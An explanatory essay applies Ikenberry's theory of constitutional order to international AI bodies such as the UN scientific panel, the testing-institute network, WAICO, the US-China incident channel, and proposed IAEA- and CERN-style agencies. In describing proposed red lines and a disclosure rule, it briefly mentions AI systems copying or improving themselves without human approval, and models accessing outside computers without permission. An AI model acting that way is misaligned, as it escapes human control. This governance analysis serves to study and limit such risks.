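# Ikenberry's four elements of constitutional order as a test for international AI bodies

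## What Ikenberry means by a constitutional order

In international relations, a constitutional order is an arrangement among states in which agreed rules and institutions restrain how each state uses its power. The term in this sense comes from G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton University who studies how states build international order and what makes it last. Four elements drawn from his work are shared rules of the game, institutional limits on power, autonomy from special interests, and entrenchment. They can be used to assess existing and proposed international bodies that deal with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), including which elements such a body could have and where rivalry between great powers would defeat it. Ikenberry developed the idea to explain what victorious states do after major wars, and the elements are easiest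 to understand in that context.

### The winner's choice

In *After Victory* (2000), Ikenberry starts from the settlements of five great wars, in 1648, 1713, 1815, 1919 and 1945. Each time, a few states came out far stronger than the rest, just when the war had destroyed the old rules and nobody had yet agreed on new ones. He compares the winner's sudden gain in power to a windfall that the state must decide how to use.

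A state that has just won a major war has three broad choices. It can dominate the other states, using its strength to win disputes over who gets what. It can abandon them, going home and leaving them to their quarrels. Or it can try to turn its temporary advantage into a durable order that they accept. The third choice is difficult because weaker states have good reason to fear the first two. A country strong enough to overrun its neighbours can easily promise to treat them fairly, and can break that promise almost as easily.

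Ikenberry argues that the winner makes its promise believable by joining institutions that bind it along with everyone else. He calls this strategic restraint, in which the leading state limits its own power in return for lasting cooperation. This also serves the winner's interests, because institutions set up at the height of its power can go on favouring it after that power has declined, an effect known as lock-in. The winner therefore gives up some gains now for a better position later. Weaker states take a risk by signing early, because doing so ties them to a much stronger state. If they expect that state to decline, they might do better to wait and bargain later.

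Ikenberry's main case is the United States after 1945. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the Bretton Woods institutions for money and finance, the United Nations, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. In his account, American officials tried to commit other countries to these institutions while keeping as much freedom of action as they could, but the institutions still put some limits on how the United States could use its position.

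In the settlements of 1648 and 1713, the winners handled the same problem more crudely, by separating the power of the major states and setting them against one another. The leading state began to tie its potential rivals into common institutions only in 1815, and did so more ambitiously in 1919 and again in 1945. Ikenberry sets out to explain this growing use of institutions, in which he finds the beginnings of a constitutional order.

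### Balance, command and consent

In *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), Ikenberry defines an international order as the settled rules and arrangements that guide relations among states. He distinguishes this from the distribution of power. Knowing which states are powerful, and how many there are, does not tell us how they will use their power or what kind of order they live in. For example, two states were dominant throughout the Cold War, but relations between them ranged from intense conflict to negotiated calm.

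Ikenberry distinguishes three ways of producing order. Under *balance*, no state dominates. When one grows threatening, the others arm themselves or ally against it, and any stability comes from the resulting stalemate. There is no authority above the sovereign state, and the aim is for each state to stay independent. Such coalitions stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler.

Under *command*, a dominant state creates the order and enforces it. Its authority comes from material power, the order serves its interests, and it rules the other parties as subjects. Examples include Rome, imperial China, the Mongols and the European colonial empires. These empires had to manage very different peoples and often bargained with them, but they backed the bargaining with force.

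Order by *consent* rests on the rule of law. Its purpose is to create public goods, benefits such as security or open trade that the members share. It may have a hierarchy, but one of leaders and followers. Constitutional order fits most naturally in this category. Ikenberry used a similar trio in *After Victory* (balance of power, hegemonic and constitutional), where "constitutional" corresponds to "consent" in the later book.

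States can consent to an unequal order. Ikenberry treats the three logics as ideal types, simplified models that real orders mix. His favourite example, the American-led order after 1945, was a clear hierarchy with liberal features. The United States supported the common rules but also enjoyed special rights and privileges under them, and Ikenberry describes it as the "owner and operator" of the system. He places such hierarchies on a spectrum from imperial to liberal. An order is more liberal the more its leading state works within agreed rules, supplies public goods, and gives weaker states "voice opportunities", or channels through which they can influence what the leading state does.

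Ikenberry thinks rules last when people have agreed to them and enough power stands behind them. In the preface to *Liberal Leviathan*, he retells the plot of the western *The Man Who Shot Liberty Valance*, in which a young lawyer brings the idea of law to a town terrorised by outlaws and survives only because a rancher shoots the chief outlaw from the shadows. In his view, both the lawyer and the rancher were necessary.

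### Limiting the returns to power

Ikenberry's central idea is that constitutional orders "limit the returns to power", which are what an actor can gain by using a temporary advantage over others. An election is the easiest example to understand.

When a governing party loses an election in a working constitutional democracy, it gives up the ministries, the budget and the power to set the legislative agenda. It keeps the seats it won, its offices and bank accounts, its members' freedom to publish and assemble, and its place on the next ballot. The winners may reverse its tax policy, but they may not arrest its leaders or cancel the next vote. Because the loss is limited in scope and duration, the party has a reason to hand over power. If the winners could take everything, it would have a reason to refuse the result and fight.

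The same reasoning applies to states. If a country pulls ahead of its neighbours in wealth or arms, institutions in an order with constitutional features restrict what it can do with the lead. Above all, they make it hard to turn a ten-year lead into a permanent one. The others can then tolerate falling behind, because they do not have to treat every shift in relative strength as a threat to their survival.

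Much of the discipline has objected that the election example does not apply to relations between states, because a defeated state, unlike a defeated party, has no courts or police to rely on. Kenneth Waltz, the most influential theorist of the realist school (which explains world politics by the distribution of power), held that domestic politics is hierarchical and international politics is anarchic, meaning that no authority stands above states. Ikenberry replies that this contrast is overdrawn, since politics inside some countries is ruthless and coercive, while some groups of states deal with each other by consent through dense institutions. *Constitutional Politics in International Relations* (Ikenberry, 1998), an earlier article, adds that the two kinds of politics look most alike at turning points after major wars, when the whole organisation of order is open to change. It describes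 constitutions at these points as "compromises or gambits" in which the leading state agrees to work within a set of rules and principles if the secondary states will do so too.

This reply weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it. The fact that some countries lack the rule of law does not show that states can have it among themselves, and nothing in the bargain supplies the missing police. Without police, states might still keep the rules because they would lose more by breaking them. *Resenha de “After Victory” de G. John. Ikenberry* (Sá, 2020), a review in Portuguese, describes this as the second half of Ikenberry's formula, in which an order is stable when the returns to power are relatively low and the returns to *institutions* are relatively high. Returns to institutions are high when the existing framework has so many connected parts, and members would lose so much by replacing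 it, that they stay even when a particular rule goes against them. Whether that is true is a factual question that has to be answered separately for each group of states.

### The four elements

*Shared rules of the game* exist when the members of an order accept the same rules and principles for making decisions and settling disputes, including members who expect to lose some of those disputes. For example, two political parties may disagree about every tax but still agree on who counts the votes and that the candidate with the most votes wins the seat.

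*Institutional limits on power* are rules and organisations that restrict what a member can do with an advantage. They matter most when they restrict the strongest member. For example, a prime minister with a huge majority still cannot imprison a newspaper editor without persuading a court. Agreement alone does not limit power. Every driver in a country agrees to keep to the same side of the road, but this takes no power away from anyone.

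A common institution has *autonomy from special interests* when it can make and carry out decisions without a particular firm, group or government using it for private ends. In domestic politics, for example, a food inspectorate has this autonomy if it can close a slaughterhouse even when the owner is the governing party's largest donor. Capture is the usual word for control of a regulator by those it is meant to regulate, as when slaughterhouses come to control the inspectorate.

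Rules and institutions are *entrenched* when they are hard to change, leave or ignore. The United States Constitution is the standard example. Amending it normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states, so a party with a bare majority can change the tax code but not the length of a senator's term.

An arrangement can have some of these properties without the others, so each has to be assessed separately. Two governments can agree on a serious limit to their power and write it into a document that either may cancel on ninety days' notice. They then have shared rules and a limit, but very little entrenchment. Entrenchment combined with capture is worse. If one industry writes the rules and they are nearly impossible to amend, entrenchment protects a bad arrangement as well as it would protect a good one. Entrenchment is therefore desirable only alongside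 the other three properties, and a body that scores high on it alone may be more dangerous than one that scores low on all four.

### How much of the list is Ikenberry's

The list of four elements is best treated as an interpretation of Ikenberry, and its wording should not be quoted as his. Neither the opening chapter of *After Victory* nor the abstract of the 1998 article sets out numbered elements, so neither settles whether there are three or four. The language in both supports some of the elements much better than others.

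Shared rules have firm support in Ikenberry's writing. His book describes states exercising power through "agreed-upon institutional rules and practices", and the abstract of *Constitutional Politics in International Relations* says the leading state accepts "a set of rules and principles". Limits on power have the firmest support, since they are the core of his definition. The book describes institutional limits on what a party or state can do with an advantage, and the abstract describes basic limits on "the exercise of power and the scope of politics". On this account, a constitution restricts how actors may use power and also removes some questions from politics entirely.

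Ikenberry describes entrenchment in other terms, writing of leading states that "lock in" a favourable order and of the "stickiness" of institutions. In his view, people construct institutions, which then constrain them through organisations, rules and routines that become more entrenched over time. Such institutions can outlive the problem for which states created them, as he thinks NATO did when the Cold War ended. He contrasts his view on this point with two rival theories. One treats institutions as contracts that states make to solve particular problems, such as a lack of information about who is cheating. The other treats them as shared worldviews that shape what states want.

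Autonomy from special interests is the doubtful element. The closest support for it is second-hand, in Sá's summary of the book's account of constitutional order. She lists binding limits on the exercise of power, broad consent to the rules, and an institutional framework that is difficult to change because political interests lack the capacity to alter it. That last clause explains why the framework is hard to change, so it is part of entrenchment rather than a fourth element. Autonomy would be a separate element only if interests also had to be unable to steer the institution's everyday decisions, since an industry can control a regulator without rewriting its founding statute.

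Ikenberry also describes postwar institutions as mechanisms of political control, which the leading state uses to hold others in a set of relations that suits it. He says institutions give advantages and resources to some and constrain others. In his account, it is normal for an institution to favour its most powerful member, so a standard that required complete independence from that member could not reasonably be called Ikenberry's.

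Institutional autonomy still belongs among the four elements, but on narrower grounds. The bargain is meant to reassure weaker states that the strong one will neither dominate nor abandon them. A common institution cannot provide that reassurance if a single government, or a handful of firms under its jurisdiction, can dictate its decisions, whatever its charter. Limits on power therefore require some autonomy to achieve their purpose. This requirement is weaker than the word "autonomy" suggests, because the strongest member may have more influence than the others as long as it cannot control the institution. A lack of autonomy also counts for less than a lack of limits on power in judging whether an arrangement is constitutional in Ikenberry's own sense.

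### A matter of degree

Ikenberry argues that orders can be more or less constitutional, depending on how much their institutions limit the returns to power. An order that rests only on a balance of power, or on a dominant state's coercion, has no constitutional characteristics. Historically, most orders have been at or near that end of the scale.

A full constitutional order is a model that none of the major settlements completely matches. Ikenberry finds traces of it in 1815, a more ambitious attempt in 1919 that failed, and the fullest version after 1945, though only among the industrial democracies. Any arrangement should therefore be judged by how far it limits the returns to power, and for whom. Ikenberry framed that test for the whole set of relations among a group of states, so applying it to a single agency needs its own defence.

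The same order can stand at different points on the scale for different members, and an average would hide the difference. Sá objects that Ikenberry selects the evidence that suits his argument, concentrating on the great powers and mentioning decolonisation only in connection with empire. If he is right, Ikenberry's high mark for the 1945 order reflects the experience of countries like West Germany and Japan. A territory still under colonial rule in 1950 was ruled by command, even if relations among its rulers and their allies rested on consent.

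An order can also turn out to be lower on the scale than it first seemed, as Ikenberry found with his own best case. He recalls in *Liberal Leviathan* that *After Victory* had made a strong claim and a weak one. The strong claim was that the United States had bound itself so thoroughly through institutions and alliances that it could no longer withdraw. The weak claim was that a president could try to withdraw but would not want to, and would face consequences if he did. The administration of George W. Bush then tried, which Ikenberry calls "an extraordinary puzzle" for his argument. He judges that the administration may well have suffered consequences, and notes that it retreated from its policies in its last years. This leaves the weak claim partly supported and the strong one in serious doubt.

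## The international AI bodies under discussion

Six bodies cover most of what governments have built and researchers have proposed for dealing with frontier AI across borders. Two already exist: a United Nations scientific panel with a companion dialogue between governments, and a network of government institutes that test AI models. Two more are partly built. The United States and China announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel in September 2026, and China is setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization with 38 founding members. The last two, an inspection agency for AI and a joint multinational laboratory, are only proposals.

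### Two catalogues from 2023

People who design international bodies for AI usually start from an older institution. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, lists three popular models: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities; CERN, a physics laboratory that European states run together; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments.

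In 2023 two groups of researchers sorted the growing number of proposals for international AI bodies. Lewis Ho and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four possible bodies. An expert commission would work out what is known about the risks, and a governance organisation would set standards and could check whether countries met them. A "collaborative" would spread access to the technology, and a safety project would give researchers the computing power and models they need to make AI safer.

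Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed the literature more widely and found seven functions. An institution might build scientific consensus, build political consensus, coordinate national policies, enforce restrictions, respond to emergencies, carry out joint research, or distribute benefits.

The six cases cover all seven functions. The UN panel works on scientific consensus and the UN dialogue on political consensus. The network of institutes coordinates how governments test models. An inspection agency would enforce restrictions, the US-China channel is meant for emergencies, a joint laboratory would do research, and China's organisation is largely about access to AI for developing countries. The cases don't match the functions exactly, since one plan for a joint laboratory also includes a worldwide ban on rival projects.

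Both catalogues sort institutions by the job they do. Two bodies with the same job can still differ in who belongs, who pays and how they reach decisions.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN's two bodies date back to September 2024, when member states adopted the Pact for the Future and decided to create a scientific panel on AI. Few international AI initiatives at the time reached beyond rich countries. The UN estimated that year that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important ones, while a hundred other states had joined none. Chesterman was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI when it drafted that estimate. He writes that when governments discussed an ambitious new institution in concrete terms, there was "no appetite and even less money" for it.

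The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution sets the terms for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its Russian text is titled *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025).

The panel has forty members, who serve for three years as individual experts and do not represent their governments. The Secretary-General nominates the members after an open call, and the General Assembly, where each country has one vote, appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

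The panel's main product is an annual report, which the resolution requires to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The panel could therefore report that a certain kind of model makes cyberattacks easier, and how strong the evidence is, but could not tell governments to ban such models. It has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's data, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

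The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting open to all UN member states, and companies, researchers and civil society groups also take part. The resolution scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The co-chairs summarize the discussion, so governments do not have to negotiate a common text, and the summary does not oblige them to act. The UN Secretariat provides staff support for both bodies.

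Agreement on the panel did not last. When the General Assembly appointed the forty experts in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel exists despite this objection, and the American vote had the same legal weight as Paraguay's.

### The network of government testing institutes

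At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United Kingdom and the United States announced government institutes to study the risks of advanced AI, and other governments soon followed. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed that these institutes would work together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

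The word "safety" soon went out of favour. Chesterman notes that within two years of Bletchley the British and American institutes had both changed their names, and that the 2025 summit had replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action". The British body is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

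The new name accurately describes the work. When a government wants to know whether a model can help someone write malicious software, its testers must choose the tasks, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts it gets. Two institutes that choose differently can get different results for the same model. Members of the network have run joint tests to find what causes these differences, first on language models answering questions and later on agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools).

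The network has no treaty and no power over its members or over AI companies. Each institute answers to its own government, which funds it, although members and private donors pledged more than $11 million at the San Francisco meeting for research on AI-generated content. The network has no voting procedure that would let a majority commit the rest. Members publish a joint statement or a testing method when they agree on one, and each government then decides whether to use it.

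Some members have legal powers of their own. The European Union takes part through its AI Office, which enforces EU rules on general-purpose models and can request information from developers. Those powers come from EU law and apply only to companies that put models on the European market. The British and American institutes have mostly tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers.

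### An inspection agency modelled on the IAEA

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of Superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI projects. This authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers used the results.

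Much research has since pursued the comparison. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them look for an input that an agency could control, as the nuclear regime controls uranium and plutonium, and settle on advanced computer chips. One example is Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), which proposes that a group of states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together keep essential inputs from countries that don't join.

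Critics have pointed out that AI has uses across the whole economy, whereas a nuclear weapon has one, that software is harder to detect than a reactor, and that private companies do much of the leading AI research. Hatz accepts that these differences are large but still finds the comparison useful, partly because it shows which nuclear methods would not work for AI.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is one of the most detailed draft treaties. Aaron Scher and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards AI far more capable than people as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI until development could safely resume. People could still use existing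 systems.

The draft relies on compute thresholds, rules that apply to any model trained with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and allows runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under monitoring. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so the ban would start at roughly a twentieth of that.

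The draft also covers chips, because a limit on training is of little use if nobody can tell who is training what. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, a data-centre processor Nvidia introduced in 2022, would have to keep it in a declared facility where the coalition could monitor it.

Some arithmetic shows how the two numbers fit together. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in practice. Sixteen of them therefore manage about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. At that rate a hidden cluster just under the limit would need

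10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years, to reach the prohibited amount. It could reach the lower threshold of 10^22 in eighteen days. An evader would have to combine many small clusters, or find a training method that needs much less compute. To deal with the second possibility, the draft also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

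A treaty of this kind would bind its member states, which would have to impose its limits on companies and laboratories in their territory. A technical body would track chips and check how their owners used them, much as IAEA inspectors compare a state's declarations about nuclear material with what they find on site.

The IAEA offers a model for how an AI body could raise money and vote. A board of 35 governments supervises its work and decides most questions by simple majority, though some, including the budget, require two thirds. No government has a veto. All members pay assessed contributions, and richer countries pay more. The IAEA's voting rules give no country a leading role, whereas the MIRI draft gives one to the United States and China from the start.

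No government has adopted the draft or opened negotiations on it. Scher and colleagues themselves write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### A joint multinational laboratory

People have used the phrase "a CERN for AI" for several different plans. Twelve European states founded CERN itself in 1954 to do physics on a scale that none of them could easily afford alone. Members fund it roughly in proportion to national income. Each has one vote in the governing council, which takes most decisions by simple majority. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

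The mildest form of the AI version is a shared research centre. European scientists have campaigned for one, partly because universities cannot buy as much computing power as the largest companies. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the comparison in February 2025 to describe a €20 billion plan to build large AI computing centres in Europe. A shared laboratory would have no authority over anyone else's research, so private companies could continue to train whatever they liked.

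*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes a far stronger plan. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The consortium (MAGIC) would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, though companies could still build narrow systems, such as a program that reads medical scans.

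Unlike CERN, MAGIC would also be highly secure and closed to outsiders. Publishing its results in full would let others build what the moratorium forbade. Its member states would support it collectively and share the benefits equitably. The paper sets out this general design but doesn't cover the politics of getting a moratorium or the detailed rules for enforcing one, so it has no worked-out equivalent of CERN's votes and contributions.

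In the 1940s, two American proposals, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and then the Baruch Plan, would have given an international organisation a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz describes how Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the idea for AI in 2024, while admitting that it would greatly limit national sovereignty and has no modern precedent.

Neither a worldwide shared laboratory nor MAGIC exists, and no governments are negotiating a treaty to create either. The two need separate treatment on the power to bind, because only MAGIC would restrict what anyone outside the laboratory may build.

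### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Two years later, at a summit in Beijing, the two countries agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials thought the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses.

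In September 2026, ahead of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more practical proposal, under which the US and China would warn each other about dangerous AI incidents (TechSpot, *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents*, 2026).

The source of the idea is less clear. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?", 2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, traces it to a near miss that CNN reported on 18 September. According to that account, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and American forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst saw that the report was baseless. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng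 met two days after CNN's story. The commentary infers a connection from these dates, but neither government has confirmed one, and the two had already agreed in May to hold talks on AI.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government has published only a short passage on AI in its account of the visit, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House version announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version uses "AI" in both places but is otherwise nearly identical, including the stated purpose of exchanging views on "risks and benefits".

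There are only two members, and neither can outvote the other. The published passages do not create a secretariat or a budget, limit what either country may build, or define "incident". According to Huxiu, as of late September the two sides had not settled who would decide that something was a serious threat to national security, or whether each could set its own threshold for reporting. A chatbot that leaks military secrets and an agent that attacks a foreign power station would both be serious, but a government might much prefer not to report the first.

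The talks excluded some subjects from the start. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said they would not cover American export controls on advanced chips. That same month, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of unauthorized distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. China rejected the accusation but remained committed to the talks.

The White House had promised that the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and Huxiu gave the venue as Shenzhen. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* described the channel as still in development. The two governments also planned to exchange methods for evaluating and testing advanced models. Hatz's review includes a relevant study of nuclear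 safety cooperation by Jeffrey Ding, who found that sharing complex safety technology takes close technical cooperation and a good deal of trust, since each side risks exposing sensitive information.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. For a year no other country formally announced that it would join. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will follow the purposes of the UN Charter and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

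Most of the first signatories were African and Asian. In *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, Stan (2026) counts ten countries from Africa and twelve from Asia, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. The United States is not a member.

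China presents the organisation mainly as a way to help poorer countries benefit from AI. In a speech covered by Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi called it a response to the Global South. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended and said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern the technology.

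WAICO's functions are mostly technical. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a telecommunications body of former Soviet states, lists common technical standards, systems that work together, and support for open-source AI. For instance, if WAICO agreed on a standard format for recording models' test results, a ministry in Laos could compare Chinese and Brazilian models more easily. The list does not include inspecting laboratories or licensing models.

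WAICO has a fuller constitution than the UN panel or the network of institutes. A Council of member states makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* explains that the Council can also admit observers and set up working groups. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, two thirds of all members must be present, and they must first try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, two thirds of those present and voting can decide.

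If all 38 founding members complete ratification, the Council would need 26 of them present. If exactly 26 attended and all voted, 18 could pass a decision against the other eight. China would have one vote, and this rule gives it no veto. Magliveras expects the arrangement to cause some problems early on.

The official account of the signing names Shanghai as WAICO's headquarters but does not identify who will fund the organisation. China was the first country to ratify the agreement, and its legislature voted to do so on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, gave the number of founding members as 38. WAICO was not yet running, but he said that China would keep working to bring it into operation. Cao and Sun (2026) reported his remarks for Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*,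 whose headline welcomed more countries to join.

### The six cases side by side

| Body | Membership | Power to bind | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Panel: 40 individual experts. Dialogue: open to all UN member states | None. The panel reports and the Dialogue discusses | Exists. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Ten founding members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU, but not China | None over members or companies. Some members have powers under their own laws | Exists, under this name since December 2025 |
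| Inspection agency (MIRI draft) | A coalition led by the US and China | Treaty limits on training, chips and research, with verification | Proposal only |
| Joint laboratory (CERN and MAGIC models) | The states that choose to fund it | CERN model: none over outside research. MAGIC: a ban on all other advanced AI development | Proposal only |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | The US and China | None in the published texts | Announced in September 2026. The channel was still in development in mid-November |
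| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members, including China and Russia, but not the US | The Council can decide by a two-thirds vote. Its listed functions do not include inspection or licensing | Treaty signed in July 2026. China has ratified it, and the organisation is still being set up |

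## Shared rules of the game

Two governments share a rule when both accept that it applies to them, even when it goes against them, and when they would usually agree on whether someone had broken it. Agreement on violations is harder to reach, and governments can agree about a great deal without it.

Shared rules require more than a shared goal, since two governments may both want to avoid an AI disaster but have no rule about who must do what to prevent one.

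Shared values do not produce a shared rule either. In *Rules of Order*, a survey of global governance, Patrick (2023) describes what happened to the "responsibility to protect", the principle that a government loses its right to non-intervention if it fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. UN member states endorsed it unanimously in 2005. In 2011 the Security Council authorised NATO's intervention in Libya, and many governments, particularly in Africa, quickly concluded that NATO had used the principle as cover for regime change. Those governments still cared about atrocities but disagreed with NATO about how much force the principle allowed.

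A vague principle can survive for decades while governments interpret it differently. The George W. Bush administration used a doctrine of pre-emption to justify invading Iraq, and insisted that the doctrine was consistent with the UN Charter, which permits force in self-defence.

A useful test of a shared rule is whether two rival governments, given the same facts, could agree on whether someone had broken it. Patrick's account of a June 2023 incident in the Taiwan Strait shows how a rule can fail this test. An American destroyer and a Canadian frigate were sailing through the strait when a Chinese warship came within 150 yards of the destroyer. All three navies knew where the ships were. Better satellite pictures would not have settled the dispute, which was about whether the American and Canadian ships had a right to be there, because China had declared the waters its own.

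Countries can live with vaguer rules at home because they have courts. The US Constitution bans "cruel and unusual punishments" without listing any, and judges decide what the ban covers. Rival governments rarely accept such a judge, so their rules need much more precise wording. (How they would get the facts in the first place is a separate problem, that of verification.)

### The principles on offer

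When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed in general terms that AI needs limits. Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), and China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also rejected global regulation of AI.

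None of this passes the test of shared rules. If a Chinese company released a model that American officials thought reckless, the officials would have no agreed list of guardrails to check it against. The two governments have had trouble even agreeing on a name for the technology. After the September summit, the White House said that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese text still used "AI".

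The most specific result in Shenzhen concerned military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement after the talks that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

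If an AI system proposed 300 targets overnight and one officer approved them all, spending twelve seconds on each, one government could say that a human took part in every decision, while the other could say that the officer hadn't really reviewed them. They might also disagree about whether sinking a patrol boat counts as a "major" action. Two years earlier, Xi and Joe Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement leaves less to dispute because it covers a single decision that very few people can make.

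Britain hopes to get many more countries to agree. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November 2026 that he would use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Disclosure is the most promising of these. A compact could require a government to tell the others within three days if a model under test in its territory gains access to outside computers without permission, and two rivals could usually agree on whether a government had done so. It is hard to imagine them agreeing on whether a government had followed a rule on "beneficial use". The compact has no text yet, so it can be judged only on what it could become.

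Researchers have published more demanding proposals, usually called red lines, meaning things that no AI system should do or that nobody should build. Chesterman regards the lack of red lines as the main gap in global AI governance, especially for AI that people could not control or contain. Matthijs Maas argues in a 2025 book, which Chesterman reviews, that bans on AI *techniques* work badly because most techniques also have harmless uses. Maas thinks red lines have a better record, but drafters have to specify the harm, which is difficult.

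A statement by Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024 shows how difficult it can be to write clear shared rules. One of its red lines was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The part about copying is fairly clear, since a program either has or has not copied itself to another machine without permission, but the part about improvement is much less clear. If AI agents write a training plan and an engineer signs it off after skimming the first page, people could disagree about whether a human has approved it.

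Chesterman adds a rule that every AI system must remain attributable to a person, company or state. This rule would be easier to apply because governments could require registration, and would then only have to agree on whether a given system had a registered owner.

### What a rule could count

The clearest arms-control rules use measurable quantities, such as the number of missiles or their range in kilometres. For frontier AI, the main candidates are the compute used to train a model, its scores on capability tests, and how well it predicts text.

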